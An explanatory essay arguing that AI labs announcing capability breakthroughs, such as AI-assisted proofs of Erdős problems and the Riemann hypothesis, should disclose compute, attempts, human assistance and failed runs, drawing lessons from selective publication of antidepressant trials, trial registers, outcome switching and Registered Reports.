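# What AI labs should disclose when they announce a capability breakthrough

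## What a capability claim says and what selection can hide

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly announce that a model has done something new, such as proving a theorem that mathematicians had worked on for decades or setting a record on a standard test. Such an announcement is a capability claim, a public statement that a model can do something, based on one or more results. Mathematicians, forecasters and governments all act on these claims, but hardly any of them can rerun the work, which often requires an unreleased model and expensive computing. They have to rely on what the lab discloses about how it got the result, and labs often disclose very little.

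In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives the general form of a claim about AI and mathematics: some AI tools will, "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision", accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. Each "some" stands for a value the speaker has yet to supply. A lab that announces a breakthrough usually describes the task in detail but frequently omits the expense, the level of supervision and the success rate.

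### Correct results and reliable models

Announcements tend to conflate the claim that a result is correct with the claim that the model can reliably solve similar problems.

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a proof is correct. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check each step, and a proof written in it is called a Lean formalisation.

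The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spaced, shows how far such a check can go. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the new library, two independent tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

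Nobody had to ask how many earlier drafts had failed. Alpöge and Claude could have thrown away ten or ten thousand and the proof would be just as valid, because the check runs on the text of the proof and on nothing else. (Drug trials are different: a trial yields a statistical estimate, so the trials that a company ran and never published change the meaning of the one it did publish.)

A Lean check leaves one gap, because the formal statement may not match the theorem people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Somebody who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the two statements. If they match and the checks pass, correctness is no longer in doubt.

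Inspecting the proof cannot show how often Claude would succeed on another problem of that rank. Estimating that rate requires the denominator, meaning the number of problems, tasks or runs from which the lab drew its reported successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the solutions that labs announce as "a numerator without a denominator".

### Compute, attempts, human assistance and failed runs

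Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) to supply what announcements leave out. It consists of 68 open conjectures from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human guidance. Their results, together with the Riemann proof, give an example of each of the four facts that an outsider needs:

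- Compute: OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used $218 of computing and 15 hours to disprove one of the conjectures.
- Attempts: Astra proved another, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, in one attempt out of three.
- Human assistance: Alpöge, in a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that he had chosen the line of attack and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.
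- Failed runs: on 56 of the other conjectures Astra made 172 attempts and resolved none.

Training compute is the computation a lab uses once, to build a model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses on a task, and a lab can raise it for a single problem by letting the model work longer or by running many copies. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that giving one mathematics model hours to think brought "surprising gains". A result produced with the compute available to an ordinary customer is therefore different evidence from a result the same model produced with a thousand times as much.

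An attempt is one run of a system on one problem under stated settings, whether or not it succeeds. The system is usually a model plus a harness, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and coordinates its runs. The harness in *FrontierMath Erdős* let the model run programs, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline store of 476,000 mathematics papers. A lab may also use best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers to one problem and the lab submits the one judged best. A reader who sees only the submitted answer cannot tell whether n was 1 or 10,000.

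The figures for Astra show why these facts matter. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300, it resolved 2 of the 68, and the whole run cost roughly $20,000. It disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405. With further attempts, many at larger budgets, the total rose to 5 of 68, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000. Yet the cheapest successful run for each of those five conjectures adds up to less than $1,600. A lab could use only true figures and still announce that it had solved five Erdős problems for $1,600.

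### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a given problem on any one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails twice running with probability (1 − p)², and k times running with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same expression for what benchmark builders call pass@k. If p = 2%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time.

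| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A model with a 2% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, tried 100 times, is about as likely to produce a success its makers can announce as a model with an 87% chance, tried once. Unless the lab discloses the number of attempts, k, an outsider can't tell from the success which of the two models it has.

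The reverse mistake is to read a few failures as proof of inability. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt will fail three times in a row about half the time. Astra could well be able to resolve some of the 56 conjectures on which it failed, typically after about three attempts each.

A theorem only needs to be proved once, but most work has to be done repeatedly, so reliability matters too. *Bank-World* (2026) tested three models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each task. In one setting, Google's Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Anthropic's Opus completed 17 at least once and six all eight times. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on which count is used. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested models on business workflows, also found a wide gap between the two measures. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of tasks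 at least once in 20 tries, but only 17.60% on every try.

The formula holds for one problem with a fixed p, but not when p is an average over many problems. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of tasks on a single try. If its chance had been 69% on every task, at least one of eight tries would almost always have succeeded, and all eight would have succeeded only 5% of the time. In fact, at least one try succeeded on 87% of tasks, and all eight succeeded on 44%. Some tasks were evidently easy for the model and others nearly impossible, and repeated tries change little in either case. For the same reason, a lab whose model solves 2% of a list of open problems cannot expect to reach the 87% that the formula predicts by trying each problem 100 times.

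Attempts at a single problem may also depend on one another. If all 100 runs start from the same mistaken idea, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success stays near 2%. If the harness gives each run a different part of the search to cover, the chance can exceed 87%, and in the extreme case it reaches 100%. Often a later run builds on an earlier one. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, lets the model repair its previous proof over up to 32 turns and reports the result as Pass@32, the same label used for 32 fresh starts. Outsiders therefore need to know whether the runs shared anything, as well as how many there were.

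This all assumes that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. Lean does that easily for formal proofs, but without such a checker, a right answer may sit unnoticed among thousands of wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, tested a small model on a standard set of mathematics problems. With 100 answers per problem, the model got at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 answers, for 98.44%. But when a majority vote or a scoring model chose the final answer, the same increase in answers raised accuracy at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

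*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines a different problem, which is that a flawed checker lets wrong answers through. Suppose a model is right on 2% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer along with 5% of the wrong ones. In a thousand attempts, the checker approves 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones. In ten thousand, it approves 200 and 490. More computing does not raise the share of right answers, so people have to sort them, which is also human assistance and can take a great deal of work. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on 700 Erdős problems and got 212 candidate solutions. Human graders found 63 of them technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem as its author had intended it.

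### Ten solved out of 20, or out of 500

Labs can also select which problems to report. Suppose one lab tries its model on 20 open problems, another tries its model on 500, and each model solves ten. Both labs can truthfully announce that their model has solved ten open problems, and both can attach a correct Lean proof of each. But a mathematician with a comparable problem could hope for a 50% chance of a solution from the first model and a 2% chance from the second.

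The success rate on hard problems is probably lower than one in 50, because the ten that were solved are likely to be the easiest of the 500. Tao (2026) saw this pattern in January in a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which recorded failures as well as successes. The true success rate was one or two percent, and the solved problems were overwhelmingly the easier ones.

Labs sometimes disclose how many problems they attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372 of them in October 2026, a rate of about 9%. For the ten results OpenAI had announced in August, however, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that there was no information on how many other problems had used up the same budget without being solved.

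Labs should also describe the problems in the denominator. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to treating Feng and colleagues' 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions the system had merely found in the existing literature, and the 700 were problems a database labelled "open", which nobody had separately confirmed. The choice of problems matters just as much. Bloom, who runs the website that collects the Erdős problems, points out that many of those solved by AI were obscure and could be solved with simple variations on known techniques. He picked the 68 in the benchmark for their difficulty and interest, so solving 2 of them may well be a stronger performance than solving 13 of the 700, even though the fractions are similar.

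Selection across problems is least likely to mislead when people have named the target beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, made this argument about the Riemann hypothesis. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This is a good argument because very few problems have that standing. It does not address how many attempts were made, how much compute was used, or how much Alpöge himself contributed to the proof.

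Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. It can build up without anyone at a lab being dishonest, through many small decisions that each seem reasonable to the person making them. A researcher whose run gets nowhere has little reason to write it up, the few reported failures attract less attention than successes, and customers and investors respond to solved problems.

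## Unpublished drug trials and the trial registers

Selective reporting is hard to measure because the results needed to measure it are unpublished. Antidepressants are an exception because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, keeps files on their trials. A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it means to use in its application, and must state beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. After the trial, the company reports the results by those methods and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse independently. The files therefore include trials that went badly as well as those that went well.

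### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these files to check the medical journals. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, including Prozac, Zoloft and Paxil. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Each trial compared a drug with a placebo (a dummy pill) as a short-term treatment for depression.

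For every trial, Turner and colleagues noted whether the FDA had judged it positive on its primary outcome, the main measure of success the company had chosen in advance. Then they looked for a matching journal article. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, asked the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. If they found no article, they counted the trial as unpublished.

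| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The questionable trials include those that missed their primary outcome but showed significant effects on several secondary ones.

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 of 51 trials reported as positive (94%), while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials positive (51%). Unpublished trials explain only about half of the difference. If the articles had matched the FDA's judgement, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive, even with the other 23 unpublished. The rest of the difference came from 11 trials that had not succeeded on their primary outcome, but whose articles presented another, favourable result as the main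 finding (outcome switching). Nine of those 11 articles left out the original primary outcome.

Turner and colleagues also compared how strong the drugs appeared to be, using Hedges's g, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third higher. The journals overstated the effect of every one of the 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. Again there were two causes. Leaving out the unpublished trials, which averaged 0.15 in the FDA's data, raised the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37. The way the articles reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41.

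An error of that size can leave a new trial too small. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is designed to detect. A researcher who planned for an effect of 0.41 when the true effect was 0.31 would recruit only about 57% of the patients required.

Each drug beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all its trials, but the journals had overstated the benefit. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held manuscripts back or editors had rejected them. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that printed the study, replied that a third of the trials it had published in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. That is slight evidence against the idea that editors simply reject negative results, since it covers only one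 leading journal. Trial size doesn't explain the pattern, because the median published trial had 153 patients and the median unpublished one had 146.

Some of the missing trials had been published, but only in articles that combined several trials. Turner and colleagues looked only for articles on single trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 had no article of their own (a higher count than Turner's 23). Nine of these had never appeared anywhere, and the other 23 had appeared in pooled articles. The pooled articles were of little use to readers, because only 12% of them examined the original question of whether the drug beat placebo. Two trials, apparently both of the drug duloxetine, appeared in 44 and 36 articles respectively, so anyone who judged the evidence by the number of articles would have counted the same patients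 dozens of times.

Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist and one of Turner's co-authors, had named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case as a literature made up only of the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance when there is none. At that rate, a company that ran 20 trials of a useless drug would have a 64% chance of at least one such result.

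Antidepressants are probably one of the worse cases, since researchers who made the same comparison for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs found less distortion. But the problem is widespread. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, found examples in 40 conditions and around 50 treatments. It collected known examples, so it cannot show how common reporting bias is among treatments in general.

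### Antidepressants approved since 2008

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. There were 30 trials, with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with the unfavourable result stated openly. That is 47%, against 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up puts the older figure at four trials out of 37, where the 2008 study had three out of 36.)

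Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two appeared only in a pooled article, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and reported a positive result. If those two count as positive, a reader of the journals would have found 17 positive trials out of 24, or 71%, while the FDA had found that half were positive.

The overstatement of effect size also shrank, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones (whose effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data). It was about zero for the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. That near-zero figure is less informative than it looks, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies rarely hide such results.

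*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* combined the 74 older trials with 31 newer ones and also examined the wording of abstracts. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable. Journals published articles on 25 of these, and ten of the articles made the result positive by dropping or switching outcomes. Of the other 15 articles, five had abstracts that still concluded that the treatment was effective. A doctor who read only abstracts would have seen ten of the 52 unfavourable results.

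### How registration works

A trial register is a public database in which the people who run a trial describe it before they have results. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what an entry must contain: the study's purpose, design, eligibility rules, locations, recruitment status, and primary and secondary outcomes. Outsiders can then learn that a trial exists and what its organisers set out to measure without waiting for an article, which may never be published.

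Companies were slow to use the register until medical journals put pressure on them. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the organisers had registered it before it began. The rule took effect in 2005, and Turner and colleagues report in the follow-up that the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months that year. Companies want to publish their successful trials but cannot tell at the start which ones will succeed, so under the rule they have to register every trial to be sure they can publish the successes.

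A trial can be registered and still never report its results. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 addressed this by making it a legal duty to register many trials and report their results. The sponsor, meaning the organisation or person with authority over the trial, must post tables of results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome. This applies whether or not a journal accepts the paper. The duty does not cover the earliest phase of drug testing, and a sponsor can apply for a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

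The law left unclear which trials it covered until officials settled the point with a detailed rule that came into force in 2017. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) describes two studies from before then. One found that 22% of trials had reported results, and the other that 13% had done so within the year, but both included trials to which the law did not apply. For about ten years, therefore, nobody outside could say how many reports were due or how many were missing.

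### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin examined whether registration affects what trials find. They used 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded between 1970 and 2012. They chose trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year because researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so unpublished trials could not distort the comparison much.

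Of the 55 trials, 30 were published before 2000, and none of these was registered before publication. Seventeen of the 30 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The other 25 were published in 2000 or later, and all were registered before publication. Only two of them (8%) showed a significant benefit. A gap this large would very rarely occur by chance.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration stopped researchers from choosing their outcome after seeing the data. Before 2000, a team could measure several outcomes and build its article around the best result. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials could have been published as successes.

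This account is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, as Kaplan and Irvin say. All the registered trials are recent and all the unregistered ones are old, so something else that changed around 2000 could explain the figures equally well. They could rule out some alternatives. If later trials had compared new drugs with effective older ones, a benefit would have been harder to find, but the share that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Ties to industry were common in the later trials, which should have produced more positive results, not fewer. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients has improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves.

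Kaplan and Irvin's list shows that 18 of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of those 18 had probably begun before anyone could register them. Registering them may have committed the researchers to an outcome before publication, but it cannot show that they chose the outcome before collecting any data.

A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments from the same years. The 30 newer antidepressant trials allow a rough version of this test, because Turner and colleagues list a public register number for 22 of them and none for the other eight. All 22 trials with a number were published in some form, but only two of the eight without one were. The FDA did not judge 15 of the 30 trials positive. Of these, six of the eight with a number were published with the result stated openly, compared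 with one of the seven without a number. Five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could explain most of the difference, and the unregistered trials may simply be older. Still, we would expect this pattern if registration makes a bad result harder to hide.

### Compliance with the 2007 law

The 2017 rule tied the duty to report results to specific fields in the register, so DeVito and colleagues could finally count the reports due. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (64%), including 1,722 (41% of all those due) that were on time. The other 1,523 trials had no posted results, and the compliance rate had not improved since July 2018.

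These figures only partly support the idea that companies hide failures. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time of universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations with many trials did far better than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. Much of the shortfall therefore looks like neglect by sponsors with little experience and nobody pressing them to report. But a company that had missed its deadline was more likely than other sponsors to leave the trial unreported. DeVito and colleagues did not examine whether the missing results were unfavourable.

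The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. The figure in DeVito's earlier count was 36%, but the two counts used different methods, so the drop may not be real. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that the FDA had not disclosed which years it examined, or how many of the studies concerned drugs and how many medical devices.

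In Europe, where similar rules apply, DeVito and colleagues cite a compliance rate of 49.5% in 2018. Formindep (2026) told the French regulator in a letter that sponsors had failed to publish results for 17 of the 25 trials due under its supervision by November 2025. The European Medicines Agency has begun to enforce disclosure, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

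When a sponsor violates the rules, the FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal Notice of Noncompliance. If the sponsor has not corrected the violation 30 days after the formal notice, the agency can impose a fine of up to $10,000 a day, a limit now adjusted for inflation. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders.

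This has changed little. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices since April 2021 and no fines against the recipients. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In October it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The letter to Duchesnay concerns a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. The company appears never to have submitted the results.

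Formal notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. The campaign group UAEM called them highly successful in getting sponsors to comply, at a time when the FDA had sent only five. Sponsors also tend to complete particular studies that the agency has asked for. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research on the studies that the FDA requests when it approves a drug. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the great majority of the results. Very few ordinary overdue trials have led to a formal notice.

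### Missing trials that outsiders can count

A trial register is useful even if sponsors often ignore it. If a public register had listed all 74 antidepressant trials in advance, with the primary outcome of each, but nobody had enforced the duty to report and the same 23 results had stayed hidden, a reader could still have checked the articles against the register. That reader would have found 37 positive trials, 14 that were not positive and 23 with no result. The share of positive trials would then have been somewhere between 50% (37 of 74), if all the missing trials had failed, and 81% (60 of 74), if all had succeeded, so the reader could have ruled out the journals' figure of 94%.

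The register achieves this because companies have to list their trials before they know the results and cannot remove the failures afterwards, so the total number of trials is known. But the range from 50% to 81% is wide, and a reader who assumed that the missing trials resembled the published ones would have estimated 73%. The FDA's figure was 51%, because 22 of the 23 missing trials were not positive. Only the missing results could have shown that, and sponsors have little reason to supply them if nobody penalises them for withholding results.

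Registration also needs to be enforced. Turner and colleagues note that many journals that claim to follow the editors' rule still publish trials registered late or not at all. If a company can wait for its results before it registers a trial, it can again choose which of its trials are counted.

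## Switched outcomes and plans fixed in advance

A company can register a trial on time, name its primary outcome, and still publish an article about a different outcome. Readers can discover the change only if somebody compares the register entry with the article. Journal editors are well placed to do this, since they see the article before publication and can refuse to print it. In late 2015 a team at the University of Oxford, led by the doctor and author Ben Goldacre, examined how well leading journals were making this comparison.

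### Sixty-seven trials in five journals

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined every trial that five medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline on what trial reports should contain. Under CONSORT, researchers may change their outcomes after a trial has begun, but their article must report and explain the change.

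For each trial, the team looked for a public protocol (the full written plan) dated before the trial began. If they found none, they used the register entry as it stood before that date. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, and noted any new outcome that the article did not declare as new. If the article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported and did not judge the reason. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

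The articles left out 19 of the 97 primary outcomes in the plans and 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. There were undisclosed departures from the plans in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). Henry Drysdale, a member of the team, gave an example in Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn’t proceed as* (2016). A kidney cancer trial had planned ten outcomes, but the article reported four and acknowledged leaving out only two of the other six. The missing outcomes included patients' anxiety and depression at six months.

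The team wrote a letter of correction to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

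The BMJ published its letters only online, and The Lancet took an average of 150 days to print one. The two journals that rejected every letter had the best records on primary outcomes, so a journal's willingness to print criticism is weak evidence of how well it reports trials. The New England Journal did much worse on secondary outcomes, and its articles left out 214 of 404. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, from the BMJ.

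### The editors' objections

The editors of Annals replied in an unsigned critique that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", because plans can turn out to be wrong and reviewers or ethics committees may ask for changes. Goldacre and colleagues agreed that changes are often justified. The editors' argument does not answer their complaint, which was that the articles did not mention the changes.

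A disputed trial in *Annals of Internal Medicine* registered its primary outcome only as "glycaemic control", without naming a measure. Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching*, took this to mean HbA1c, the usual measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The trial's article reported HbA1c as a secondary outcome, with no significant change. Its primary outcomes were fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, which had both changed significantly but were not in the register entry. The editors replied that the researchers had defined glycaemic control differently. That may be true, but the entry was so vague that readers could not tell whether the researchers had chosen their measures after seeing the data.

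The Annals editors also objected that register entries are often outdated or vague, and said they relied mainly on protocols. But none of the five Annals trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began, so outsiders could not have repeated the editors' check. JAMA and the New England Journal said they lacked the space to report every outcome, but Goldacre and colleagues pointed out that the same articles included new ones. The New England Journal added that any interested reader could compare the documents, though this can take up to seven hours.

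The New England Journal also gave journalists a list of six errors it believed the team had made on a hepatitis C trial. The team rejected all six. In one case the editors had mistaken a result from the fourth week of treatment for one from four weeks after treatment ended. Feedback from the researchers who ran the trials did uncover two mistakes, out of 756 discrepancies.

Researchers who had run a BMJ trial raised a better objection. They had measured depression and anxiety at several times, and the team counted each time as a separate outcome, so 21 of the journal's 25 undeclared outcomes came from this one trial. The rule is reasonable because a treatment may look better at one time than another, and researchers could pick the best. But it makes the total of 365 a poor guide to how serious the misreporting was. The team also did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better.

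In a companion *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed 20 research teams' replies to the published letters. Eight teams clearly acknowledged a discrepancy. Three others thought their mistake was not updating the register to match the article, but doing so would have hidden the switch.

### How often primary outcomes change

The direction of the changes matters, because switching outcomes at random adds confusion but does not systematically exaggerate a treatment's benefits. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials, approved by two Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995, with the published articles. Of the 82 trials that defined a primary outcome in either place, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy. The article demoted a planned primary outcome in 26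 trials, omitted one in 20, and introduced one that the protocol did not mention in 11 (some trials fell into more than one group). None of the articles disclosed the change.

The changes to primary outcomes did not clearly favour good results. In 16 of the 51 trials they favoured statistically significant results, in 14 they favoured non-significant ones, and the rest were mixed or unclear. The bias was clearer across all outcomes, primary and secondary. The odds that an article fully reported a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant, which corresponds to reporting 71% of significant results in full and 50% of the others. For harms the odds were 4.7 times as high. Of the 49 researchers who answered a questionnaire, 42 said at first that they had no unreported outcomes, but the documents showed that all 42 had some.

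These trials began before registers were in general use, but later studies have found that the problem persists. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (2019) examined 559 published trials. For 170, the registered and published outcomes could not be compared because the researchers had not registered the trial, had registered it after it ended or had not clearly described a primary outcome. Of the other 389 trials, 130 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. So only 259 of the 559 trials (46%) had registered a clear primary outcome in time and kept to it.

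Researchers can also edit a register entry. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) checked every version of the entries for 292 trials from German university hospitals. In 41% of trials, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the latest version. Including the earlier versions raised the figure to 55%, though many of the changes were minor. In 41 trials, the latest entry matched the article exactly, and only the older versions showed that the outcome had changed after the trial began.

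### The CONSORT checklist and flow diagram

CONSORT dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) revised it into a checklist of 30 items, three of which are directly relevant to switching. Authors must say where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. They must define each planned outcome by what they measured, how they analysed it and at what time, so "glycaemic control" would not be enough. They must also list and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses.

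The guideline also includes a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers screened, enrolled and assigned to each treatment, how many in each group dropped out or were lost to follow-up, and how many remained in the final analysis. A reader can then see, for instance, that a drug's good average came only from the patients who could tolerate it.

Chan and colleagues drew a diagram of the same kind for their own study, with trials in place of patients:

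| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications to the ethics committees | 1,403 |
| Excluded, mostly as non-randomised studies or amendments to earlier ones | 1,129 |
| Randomised trials | 274 |
| Never begun, never finished or never published | 172 |
| Published trials compared with their protocols | 102 |

The 51 trials with a major discrepancy are 62% of those that defined a primary outcome, 50% of those published and 19% of all the randomised trials the committees approved. Given the number of trials at each stage, readers can calculate any of these percentages and choose the one relevant to their question.

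It is hard to establish whether the CONSORT checklist improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, but those journals may have been more careful to begin with. A checklist also does little if editors do not enforce it. The five journals in the Oxford study were all listed as endorsers, but the New England Journal told the team that it had never required authors to comply.

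### Accepting a study before its results exist

In a Registered Report, the editor decides whether to accept a study before the researchers collect any data. The journal Cortex introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes. If the editor approves it, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After approval, they can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's permission. They may add analyses they thought of later, but they must label them as such.

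Registered reports remove two motives for selective reporting, since a negative result no longer prevents publication and switching outcomes no longer makes it more likely. Reviewers also approve the plan and later check the finished paper against it, whereas they may never open an ordinary preregistered plan. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared psychology studies with and without preregistration and found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents researchers from searching their data for significant results.

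*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Some of the gap could have other causes. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt and keep safer ones for ordinary papers. A Registered Report may also repeat an earlier experiment because somebody suspects the original result was false. In a preprint of *An excess of positive results*, the gap remained nearly as large when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications. Researchers who volunteer for a strict format may be more careful than their colleagues in other ways.

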